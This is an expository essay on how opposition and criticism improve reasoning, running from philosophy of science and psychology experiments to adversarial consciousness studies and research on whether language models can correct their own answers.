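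Others have objected to the effort the method requires. Johnson, quoted in a web article that shares Chamberlin's title, *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, said that no laboratory tests every possible answer, and that scientists quickly weigh the possibilities and then test one. *Revisiting Chamberlin* (Elliott and Brook, 2007) defends the method and connects it with model selection, a branch of statistics that compares several models against the same data.

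Platt's version also loses Chamberlin's allowance for several causes acting together. An experiment designed to exclude either the glaciers or the rivers would have been a mistake, because both helped to form the lakes. Exclusion works well when the alternatives are incompatible, as they were for the strands of DNA.

### Facts that only a rival reveals

Chamberlin and Platt valued rival hypotheses mainly because they help people treat the evidence fairly. The Austrian philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought that scientists would never find some of the evidence without a rival theory. He therefore advised them to develop theories that contradict the accepted one, even when the accepted one fits every known fact.

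Feyerabend's main example was Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, which the botanist Robert Brown studied in 1827. The second law of thermodynamics, in its original strict form, says that heat from a liquid at an even temperature cannot keep turning into motion. The jiggling particles break this rule, but showing this directly would have required measuring a particle's exact path and the minute amount of heat that the liquid lost to it. Feyerabend argued that no instrument could do this. For decades the jiggling seemed to have no bearing on the second law.

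The rival was the kinetic theory, which holds that heat is the random motion of molecules. In 1905 Einstein used it to calculate how far molecular collisions should carry a particle. The typical distance grows with the square root of time, so a particle typically drifts twice as far in four minutes as in one. Jean Perrin's measurements agreed, and physicists came to accept that the second law holds only statistically. They had been able to see the particles' motion since 1827, but they needed the kinetic theory to recognise that it refuted the strict version of the law.

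This seems to be a real benefit of opposition, separate from fairness. However, the example supports less than Feyerabend wanted. Physicists had worked on the kinetic theory for half a century before it produced a prediction that Perrin could test, so the case shows the value of a well-developed rival theory but gives little evidence for the value of having many.

### How a theorem survived its counterexamples

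Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument is on one side. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, describes a case that suggests otherwise. He wrote it as a dialogue in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in the footnotes.

The class is discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler noticed that if V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811:

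1. Imagine that the surface is made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Only F has changed, so the total should now be 1. For the cube it is 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube needs five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the original solid must have had a total of 2.

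Then a pupil describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole entirely inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another counterexample is a square picture frame made of four pieces of wood with mitred corners, which gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Simon Lhuilier published both kinds soon after Cauchy's proof. He got the idea of the hollow cube from a mineral collection in which some crystals contained other crystals.

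One pupil replies that the hollow cube is not a polyhedron at all. He calls it a monster, or perhaps two polyhedra, and changes the definition to exclude it. Lakatos called this monster-barring. Each new counterexample then requires a new definition, until another pupil suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. That would end the argument, but the theorem would be true by definition and no longer informative. Real mathematicians did this too, and Ernest de Jonquières was still ruling out hollow cubes and picture frames by definition almost eighty years after Lhuilier. Anna could have answered Ben the same way, by deciding that the remaining accidents at the junction were not really crashes.

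In exception-barring, the pupils admit the counterexamples and list them as exceptions. The theorem now covers all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. But two pyramids joined along one edge have neither, and their total is 3, not 2. A more cautious pupil restricts the theorem to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The formula holds for these, but the restriction also excludes many other solids that satisfy it, such as an L-shaped block (12 − 18 + 8 = 2), and doesn't explain why the formula fails for the picture frame.

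The teacher prefers lemma-incorporation, in which the class looks for the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks. A picture frame with one face removed can't be stretched flat, so step 1 fails. The teacher makes that step a condition of the theorem, which now covers only "simple" polyhedra, those that can be stretched flat after a face is removed. This condition also excludes the hollow cube and the joined pyramids, although the class had only the picture frame in mind.

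A pupil then puts a small cube on top of a large one. The result is simple, but it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 11 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 3. This time the fault is in step 2. The top of the large cube is now a ring around the small one, and a single line across a ring does not divide it, so the line adds an edge without adding a face. The teacher also requires, therefore, that a line across any face must divide it.

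The final theorem is better than the first guess because the objections showed where the proof was weak. It also pointed towards a new subject, topology, which studies what stays the same when shapes stretch. In topology, V − E + F is a property of a surface, equal to 2 for a sphere and 0 for a doughnut or a picture frame. Bağçe and Başkent (2009) describe the topology behind each of Lakatos's counterexamples.

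Lakatos's classroom is a tidied version of one episode, so it can't show how often mathematics grows this way. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) agrees that the class found a valuable property, since it picks out the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere, but objects that Lakatos credits such changes to his own method. Even the teacher in the classroom concedes that proofs mainly improve conjectures in young, growing theories.

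### The case for commitment

The historian Thomas Kuhn thought that Popper had mistaken rare moments for the whole of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", in which they accept a common framework, or paradigm, and use it to solve detailed puzzles. If a prediction fails, they usually blame the scientist and keep the theory. They look for another framework only when serious failures accumulate.

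Kuhn's reason was that a group that keeps debating its foundations never gets round to the precise and expensive work that shows where a theory fails. His example was the Moon's orbit. The point where the Moon comes closest to the Earth slowly moves around, and for about sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half of the observed movement. Some mathematicians, including Alexis Clairaut, proposed changing the law of gravity. Then Clairaut discovered that the law was right and the calculations had been too rough. If everyone had followed Popper's advice strictly, they might have dropped a good theory because of a mistake in the mathematics.

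Popper accepted part of this. He later wrote that dogmatic scientists have a role, because people who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are.

Lakatos, too, defended a form of stubbornness when he turned from mathematics to natural science. He held that scientists work in research programmes, each with a "hard core" of claims its members agree not to give up and a "protective belt" of other assumptions they may change. The core of Newton's programme was his laws of motion and gravity. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found Neptune within a degree of where Urbain Le Verrier had told them to look. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity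 later explained Mercury's orbit.

The move looks like monster-barring in both cases, but Lakatos distinguished them by their results. A programme is progressive if its changes lead to new predictions that turn out to be right, and degenerating if they only patch up failures. Feyerabend objected that Lakatos set no time limit, so a scientist could always say that a degenerating programme was about to recover. That is a fair criticism of the theory as a guide for individuals, but it matters less if other scientists are already working on a rival, because then nobody has to know exactly when to give up.

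### Opposition within a community

Kuhn and Popper can both be partly right if the opposition comes from the community as a whole. Helen Longino, an American philosopher, developed this view in the 1990s. She argued that data support a hypothesis only when combined with background assumptions, and that scientists who all share an assumption are unlikely to notice it. One of her examples concerns chipped stones from early human sites. Researchers who assumed that hunting by men drove human evolution saw the stones as hunting tools. Others, who emphasised women's gathering of food, saw them as tools for preparing plants. The stones were compatible with both interpretations, and the disagreement revealed the assumption.

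Longino set out four conditions that a community must meet for criticism to work:

- It has recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and values criticism as well as new results.
- Its members respond to criticism, so that beliefs change over time.
- It has shared public standards, which critics can appeal to.
- It gives people equal intellectual authority, apart from real differences in expertise, so that nobody's view wins because of their power.

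The second condition excludes communities that merely tolerate critics. The third requires critics to say something that bears on the community's aims. Longino's conditions describe what good criticism needs, but not how much better a community does when it meets them.

Philip Kitcher approached the same question through the division of labour. Suppose ten laboratories are trying to solve a problem, and one of two approaches will work. If all ten choose the more promising approach, they have a 60% chance of success. If only eight do, their chance falls slightly, to 58%, because the last two laboratories were adding little. The two laboratories that take the rival approach have a 10% chance. Dividing the work raises the community's total chance to 68%, although each laboratory would be right to say that the first approach is more likely to succeed.

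Kitcher suggested that ambition can help produce this division. When all ten laboratories work on the favourite, each has a 6% chance of winning. If a laboratory alone on the rival approach would have an 8% chance, a selfish laboratory would switch. A second would not, because two laboratories on the rival approach would have only 5% each, while those still on the favourite would have more than 6%. Selfishness therefore divides the laboratories nine to one, which gives a total chance of success of 67%, close to the best available. Michael Strevens later argued that science's priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, helps distribute scientists well among research programmes. Both accounts assume that scientists have a reasonable idea of each approach's chances, but they often don't.

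### When less communication helps

In Kitcher's model the chances are fixed, but in real science people learn as they go, and they learn from each other. Kevin Zollman used a computer model, adapted from economics, to study what happens then. Here is a version about medicine, with simple numbers:

1. Doctors know that the standard treatment works for 50% of patients. A new one works for either 60% or 40%, and the truth is 60%.
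2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new treatment is better.
3. In each round, doctors who are more than 50% confident try the new treatment on ten patients. The others use the standard one, which teaches them nothing about the new one.
4. Each doctor updates by Bayes' rule on their own results and on those of the doctors they are connected to.
5. The rounds continue until everyone is almost certain that the new treatment is better, or until everyone has stopped using it.

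If every doctor stops using a new treatment that is actually better, no more evidence about it arrives and the mistake is permanent. Bad luck can cause this. Suppose one doctor sees only three successes in ten, which is unusual but possible. Each success multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by two-thirds, so the odds fall to about a fifth of what they were. A doctor who was 80% confident in the new treatment is now 44% confident and stops using it.

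If all the doctors are connected, they all see this result at once. Unless other results offset it, everyone who was at 80% or below stops testing. If the doctors form a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, the bad result reaches three people. The rest carry on, and their results can persuade the others to resume testing. In Zollman's simulations, doctors in a ring reached the truth more often than doctors in a fully connected network, though they took longer. Philosophers call this the Zollman effect, and the temporary variety that produces it transient diversity.

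Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers. Early in the twentieth century, some doctors suspected that bacteria caused them. On the usual account, doctors abandoned the idea after a large study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for discovering the bacterium responsible. However, in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann found signs that doctors had already given up on the idea before Palmer published. The researchers doubt that the case shows any harm from too much communication and suspect that other examples will be hard to find.

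The effect is also fragile within the model. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) varied the settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* and found that it appears only when learning is hard because the community and the experiments are small and the two options are almost equally good. Otherwise, cutting communication mostly delays agreement. Scientists rarely know which situation they are in, so Rosenstock and colleagues call less communication "a robustly poor recommendation". They still think transient diversity itself is valuable.

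There are other ways to maintain diversity. In Zollman's later work, doctors with strong initial opinions could share everything and still do well, because one bad result did not change their minds. Kuhn's stubborn scientists therefore have a useful role. But when stubborn doctors also communicated poorly, the group took far too long to agree. *Better than Best* models scientists who copy solutions from one another. A group does better in the long run if its members adopt any solution that improves on their own than if they always adopt the best one available, because they don't all settle on the same solution too soon. In *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity*, scientists who value different things can help each other if they report every approach they discover, even those they dislike, because an approach that one thinks worthless may be what another needs.

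The doctors in Zollman's model never raise objections. They share results and differ only in which treatment they use, so the model gives a reason to keep rival theories in use but doesn't test whether criticism improves them, as it did in Lakatos's classroom. Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the mechanisms that preserve variety can also prevent a community from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. In the medical example, some patients would keep receiving the worse treatment after the evidence had become clear.

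## Does organised disagreement improve human judgement?

The doctors in Zollman's model weigh every result by Bayes' rule. Real people tend to look for evidence that fits what they already think, and to judge such evidence more favourably. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, and they have tested several ways of using disagreement to correct it.

### How people protect their own ideas

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. To discover it, the students proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set followed it. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

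Many students guessed that the numbers had to go up by two. A student with this guess might try 8, 10, 12 and then 14, 16, 18, hear "yes" both times, and announce the wrong rule. The student could find the mistake by proposing a set that broke the guess, such as 1, 17, 23, and learning that it followed the rule too.

Only six students got the rule right the first time they announced one. They had tried eight sets on average, and more of those sets conflicted with their written ideas than agreed with them. The 22 who first announced a wrong rule had tried fewer than four, most of which fitted their ideas. Ten of the 22 got the rule right at their second attempt, after Wason told them they were wrong. But three students announced the same rule again in different words. One had said that the middle number was the average of the other two. She later announced that the third number was the second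 plus the difference between the first two, which is the same rule.

In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha defended the students' strategy of testing examples that fit their guess. If the rule had been "numbers below ten that go up by two", trying 8, 10, 12 would have refuted the guess. The strategy fails only when the true rule is broader than the guess, and nobody knows beforehand whether it is. This failure comes from the structure of the problem and doesn't require pride in the guess, so a machine could make the same mistake.

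Motives matter more when people already care about the answer. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 students two supposed studies of the death penalty, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. Supporters and opponents each rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing, and the two sides reported moving further apart after reading the same evidence.

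Some of this may be reasonable, since someone with good grounds for a belief should be more suspicious of a study that contradicts it. But that suspicion comes from the belief, so it can't also make the belief more probable.

The finding that people scrutinise opposing arguments more harshly has held up better than the finding that mixed evidence drives people further apart. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) showed that people spend longer on arguments they disagree with and work harder to refute them. However, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* reported that mixed evidence only occasionally pushes people from a moderate view to an extreme one. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments and found no sign that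 unwelcome information made people hold their original views more strongly.

### Considering the opposite

The simplest remedy is to make people imagine the other side. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, repeated the death penalty experiment but told participants to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. This reduced the bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A second experiment, in which people tested a first impression of someone's personality, had a similar result.

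The method also works on experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car after suggesting a high or low price. Such a suggestion, called an anchor, usually pulls people's estimates towards it, but it had less effect on experts who first listed arguments against the suggested price.

Telling people to be fair appeals to good intentions, which most think they already have. The instruction to "consider the opposite" gives them something specific to do, so it might also help a reasoner without human motives. But someone working alone can consider only the objections they think of themselves.

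### Why groups sometimes reason better

In 1966 Wason devised another puzzle, the selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Most choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

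David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of this task to 143 students in 1998. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% were right, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six. If each student has a 9% chance of being right, a group of five has a 38% chance (1 − 0.91⁵) of including at least one student who is right, and a group of six has a 43% chance. The groups therefore did better than we would expect if they had simply adopted the answer of any member who already knew it. The samples were small, but the gap is large, and the researchers attributed it to the arguments that group members built together.

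Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber made results like this central to their argumentative theory of reasoning in 2011. They proposed that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to evaluate other people's arguments. On this view, confirmation bias is useful to someone making a case, because reasons for the other side would not help them persuade anyone. It does little harm in a discussion, where opponents supply those reasons, but it misleads people who think alone.

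The theory implies that people are more critical of other people's ideas than of their own, and some evidence supports this. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students consistently tried to disprove hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with the hypotheses.

Edwards and Smith's results are less favourable to the theory, because their participants were biased even when judging other people's arguments. Mercier and Sperber can reply that listeners reason well when they care more about the truth than about winning, but this makes the theory harder to test. Some philosophers accept that reasoning works best in groups but think it evolved to help groups find the truth, by sharing out the work of finding arguments and checking for errors. Experiments that give students card tasks can't easily separate these accounts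 of how reasoning evolved.

The benefit may not require argument. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, people worked on the selection task through competitive auctions instead of discussion, and learned as much as groups usually do. The researchers credited pooled information and the feedback participants got from their payoffs. Both could help any reasoners that have different information or make different mistakes.

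Unlike many disputes, the selection task has an answer that people can recognise once someone explains it. Moshman, reviewing the wider evidence, notes that groups can also be less rational than their members.

### Assigned opponents and sincere ones

Business decisions are closer to these harder cases, and researchers have tested two ways of building opposition into them. In devil's advocacy, some members of a group propose a plan and others criticise it. In dialectical inquiry, the critics must also produce a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate both plans before agreeing on one.

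In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared these methods with a consensus approach, in which group members talk until they agree. In the study's ratings, both kinds of organised conflict led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again.

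*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with what its members produced alone. Groups that used either form of conflict did better than their average member, while consensus groups did not. The consensus groups seem to have failed to use abilities they already had.

Researchers have not settled which form of conflict is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* reports an experiment with 25 groups in which devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* reports that in past research both methods beat relying on experts without any conflict. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found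 firmer support for devil's advocacy than for dialectical inquiry. Criticism alone may therefore provide much of the benefit, without the work of building a rival plan.

Mill wanted people to hear objections from those who believed them, because he expected believers to argue harder. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether sincerity matters when the arguments are the same. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes the design. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read messages that seemed to come from three other people, though the researchers had written them beforehand. Two of these people favoured a low award, as the participant did, and the third either agreed or argued for a high one. Some participants believed the dissenter was sincere, while others believed the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's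 advocate.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for their original view, while those who had faced sincere dissent thought more widely. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. Sincere dissent led to better results than a devil's advocate did, even when the devil's advocate was known to hold the view they were defending.

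Mill was right that sincerity helps, but his explanation is incomplete. The arguments in the first experiment were identical, so the difference must have come from how participants responded to them. Perhaps people feel free to dismiss someone who is only playing a part. That reaction depends on human ideas about motives, and a reasoner that considered only the content of an objection would not show the effect. The findings are compatible with the business experiments, since an assigned critic can be worse than a sincere one and still better than none.

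### Rivals who agree on a test

Scientists often have sincere opponents, but each side usually runs its own experiments. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, tired of hostile exchanges with his critics, proposed an alternative called adversarial collaboration. Before collecting data, the rivals design a test together and write down what each expects and which results would change their minds. A neutral arbiter keeps the records and controls the data. Kahneman tried this with Ralph Hertwig in a 2001 study of errors in judging probability, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. He and Hertwig still interpreted the results differently.

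Writing down predictions in advance should help any reasoner, because it is easy to explain a result afterwards, as Platt's chemistry professor did twice in one lesson. Consciousness research especially needs this practice. Mudrik (2025) cites an analysis showing that an experiment's methods predict which theory it will support, regardless of its results.

The largest attempt so far is by the Cogitate Consortium, which tested two of these theories. Global neuronal workspace theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene and others, holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network, in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi and others, identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole. Its proponents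 expect to find such a network mainly at the back of the brain.

In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed 256 people clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 people, magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and electrodes inside the skull in 34 epilepsy patients. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions and on what would count as passing or failing. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

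The first test examined where the brain holds information about what a person sees. Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would hold it. Integrated information theory predicted that the back of the brain would hold the most, and that adding prefrontal signals would not help. A computer program could distinguish faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using electrode data from the back of the brain and about 70% using data from the front, compared with 50% by guessing. It could identify which way a face was turned only from the back. The magnetic sensors picked up a faint trace of this information at the front, but the signal may have leaked from elsewhere. Adding prefrontal signals did not improve accuracy.

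The second test concerned the timing of brain activity. Integrated information theory predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the picture did. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared. At the back, activity at 25 of 657 electrodes matched the picture's duration, which was enough for integrated information theory to pass, although information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second. At the front, many electrodes responded when the picture appeared, but in the planned analysis none of the 655 showed both bursts.

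The last test looked for synchrony, meaning coordinated activity in different brain areas. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony between early visual areas and those that recognise faces and objects. Workspace theory predicted brief synchrony between the recognition areas and the prefrontal cortex. The agreed measure supported neither prediction. Another measure, not in the original plan, found the brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex but no lasting synchrony between the visual and recognition areas.

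### Did anyone change their mind?

Supporters of integrated information theory said the results backed their overall claim about the back of the brain. They accepted that the synchrony prediction had failed, but thought this was probably because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted.

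Defenders of workspace theory replied in *GNW theoretical framework* that the study had confirmed several key predictions, including the burst when a picture appears. They added that it could not test their most central claim, about how conscious and unconscious processing differ, because every picture was clearly visible. This is a limitation, but their side had approved the design. Ferrante and colleagues argue that clear pictures make a failure harder to explain away, since the signals were strong. They find the missing second burst especially surprising because people's experience had plainly changed.

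Neither side gave up its theory, and the test didn't require them to. It concerned where and when each theory predicts brain activity, so both sides could revise those predictions (what Lakatos called the "protective belt") and keep the central idea (the "hard core"). The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, doubted that it tested the theories meaningfully. Zimmer (2025) reports that Lau then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that criticised the project and called integrated information theory pseudoscience.

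Human motives explain some of this resistance. "We are not incentivized to kill our own ideas," Lucia Melloni, one of the project's leaders, told Zimmer. Another neuroscientist, Anil Seth, said that such a project can at best change the minds of other people. But a reasoner with no career to protect would still have to decide which assumption to give up after a failed prediction, which is known as the Duhem-Quine problem.

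The project narrowed the dispute. Workspace theorists now have to explain the missing second burst, and their rivals have to find the lasting synchrony or stop relying on it. The process was slow and expensive, and *Methodological issues in consciousness research* objects that nobody can repeat it for more than two dozen theories.

Later projects address some of the weaknesses. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from the brain in more detail. Another consortium is comparing integrated information theory with a different set of rivals. Its members register every theory's predictions beforehand, as *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* explains,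 and they will use Bayesian methods to combine the results of their experiments.

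## Can a language model correct its own answers?

Whatever led a language model to a wrong answer may also make that answer look right when the model checks it. The model may therefore miss its own mistakes even though, unlike a scientist, it has no career to protect. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model tries to correct its answer without outside information about whether the answer was right.

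### Answer, critique, revise

The standard procedure is Self-Refine, a 2023 method by Aman Madaan and colleagues. A model writes an answer, critiques it, and revises it based on the critique. The model repeats this cycle until it finds nothing to fix or reaches a set number of rounds. Each step is a prompt to the same model, so the method needs no training.

The same year, Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion, a method for agents. The agent attempts a task and learns whether it succeeded, for example by testing a program it wrote. If it failed, it writes a note about what went wrong and keeps the note for the next attempt. The test result comes from outside the model, so this self-correction is not purely intrinsic.

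Later in 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues removed the outside help and found that models often made their answers to reasoning problems worse. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, reanalyses one of their results. GPT-4 first solved 191 of 200 school maths problems, but had only 183 right after reviewing its own work once. In another version of the test, it revised only the answers that the researchers knew to be wrong, and its score rose to 195. This gave the model crucial help, because it didn't have to decide which answers to leave alone.

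Those models are now obsolete, and later work has narrowed the finding. Self-correction helps a great deal on some tasks, and some of the gains and losses researchers measured had little to do with reasoning.

### Counting what gets fixed and what gets broken

The effect of a revision on accuracy follows from simple accounting, with every term a percentage of all the questions:

new accuracy = old accuracy + wrong answers fixed − right answers broken

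As Reitich points out, GPT-4's net loss of eight correct answers doesn't show how many answers it fixed and how many it broke. It started with nine wrong answers, so it might have fixed none of them and broken eight right ones, or fixed all nine and broken seventeen. To find out, researchers have to record whether each answer was right before and after the model revised it.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, kept such records. They asked models to answer questions and then to review their own answers without tools or hints. The tests included satisfiability puzzles, a set of hard reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), and expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Some of their results, in percent, were:

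| Model and task | Right at first | Fixed | Broken | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice BBEH | 35.00 | 12.75 | 13.25 | 34.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability puzzles | 75.64 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple-choice BBEH | 84.00 | 4.00 | 2.93 | 85.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, satisfiability puzzles | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.16 | 10.56 | 9.32 | 35.40 |

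When Claude Haiku reviewed its answers to the BBEH questions, 26% of them switched between right and wrong, but the switches nearly cancelled out and its accuracy changed by only half a point. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same model got 11% right at first, then changed about three-quarters of those answers to wrong ones. Many of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which a second guess could easily undo.

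### Why checkable tasks are different

A satisfiability puzzle lists conditions and asks for a set of true or false values for the variables that meets them all. Take three conditions, "A or B", "not A, or C", and "not B, or not C". Suppose a model proposes that A, B and C are all true. The first two conditions hold, but the third fails. The failure shows where to look, because only changing B or C can repair it. Making B false meets all three conditions.

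Solving a large puzzle can take a long search, since a change that satisfies one condition may violate another. Checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the conditions, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing the solution looked when the model wrote it. If every condition holds, the model has a decisive reason to keep its answer. This probably explains why none of the five models that Stav and colleagues tested on these puzzles changed correct answers to wrong ones more than 2.1% of the time.

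A question about which film someone would enjoy offers nothing similar to check. On film recommendation, one of the 23 kinds of task in BBEH, reviewing lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on average. It raised accuracy by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house, given a list of clues. Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate how easily one could verify an answer to each kind of task. The higher the rating, the more accuracy tended to improve with reviewing (a rank correlation of 0.65). However, accuracy rose only 3.1 points on the task rated easiest to verify, and zebra puzzles got a below-average rating. Zebra puzzles did get the highest rating for how much reasoning they require, and higher reasoning ratings also went with larger gains.

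Another reason for caution about the satisfiability results is that the second prompt told the model to check the conditions one by one, while the first only asked it to solve the puzzle. A single longer attempt with the instruction to check each condition might have done as well.

### Why stronger models gain less

On the satisfiability puzzles, Mistral Large gained 30 points and Gemini 3 Pro gained three, which was the most it could gain. But a high starting score also makes any gain harder, because the model has more right answers it could change to wrong ones and fewer wrong answers to fix.

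A model that starts with three-quarters of its answers right has three right answers for every wrong one, so to break even it must fix wrong answers at three times the rate at which it breaks right ones. Reitich calculates that at 95% accuracy the ratio is 19 to one. A model at that level will lose accuracy if it breaks more than one in 19 of its right answers, even if it fixes every mistake. Gemini 3 Pro came close to breaking even on the BBEH questions. It fixed a quarter of its wrong answers and broke only 3.5% of its right ones, but gained just one point of accuracy. It would have lost accuracy if it had broken 5%.

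Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may also correct themselves while reasoning towards their first answer, which leaves fewer errors for a second pass to fix. The remaining errors may be harder to fix too. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, cites an analysis by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, whose errors were deeper.

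One remedy is to revise only the answers the model is unsure about. This works only if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong, and Lee found little sign of that. Six models had to match short handwritten texts to their authors' ages. For five of the models, stated confidence was unrelated to accuracy or was higher when they were wrong. Lee used only three texts, so the result may not apply to other tasks.

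Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, tested selective revision more broadly, using several measures of confidence on 25 combinations of model and task, mostly with small models. The smallest models had mistakes to fix, but their confidence didn't reliably identify them. The larger ones rarely changed an answer, so there was almost nothing to select. Only one combination looked promising, and selective revision improved its accuracy by half a percentage point on questions set aside for a final test.

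### Thesis, antithesis, synthesis

In an ordinary review, a model can simply approve what it has written. Some researchers therefore require it to argue against itself, using the three-part formula that people associate with Hegel. The version in Abdali, Solodko and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflecting Large Language Models*, has these steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It imagines being someone who has noticed a defect in the answer, and writes an opposing view that corrects the defect.
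3. It writes a third view that unites the first two and explains where they agree and differ.
4. The third view becomes the new answer, and the process can start again.

Unlike in Hegel's dialectic, the model picks the line of attack, and Abdali and colleagues acknowledge that no logical necessity is involved.

The three-part method was more accurate than Self-Refine in 15 of 20 comparisons, covering five models and four sets of questions. It was equally accurate in three and less accurate in two. On school maths problems, GPT-4o scored 95.5% with the three-part method and 95.4% with Self-Refine. The difference was larger on a set that varies the wording and numbers of such problems, where GPT-4o scored 88.4% with the three-part method and 85.2% with Self-Refine.

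Self-Refine is a useful control because it also takes several steps, so a second try alone doesn't explain the gain. But Abdali and colleagues did not match the amount of text each method generated, or compare either method with a majority vote among independent answers. They also ran their method with two settings for output randomness and reported the better result for each test. Scores under the two settings differed by up to 1.3 points, more than some of the gains.

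The master's thesis *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026) shows how much the choice of control matters. Candussio gave small models questions that required combining several passages of text. The model first had to choose an option immediately (the thesis), then commented on that choice and argued for either the same option or another (the antithesis), and finally considered both responses and decided (the synthesis). On one set of questions, Phi-3-mini's accuracy rose from 53% to 81%.

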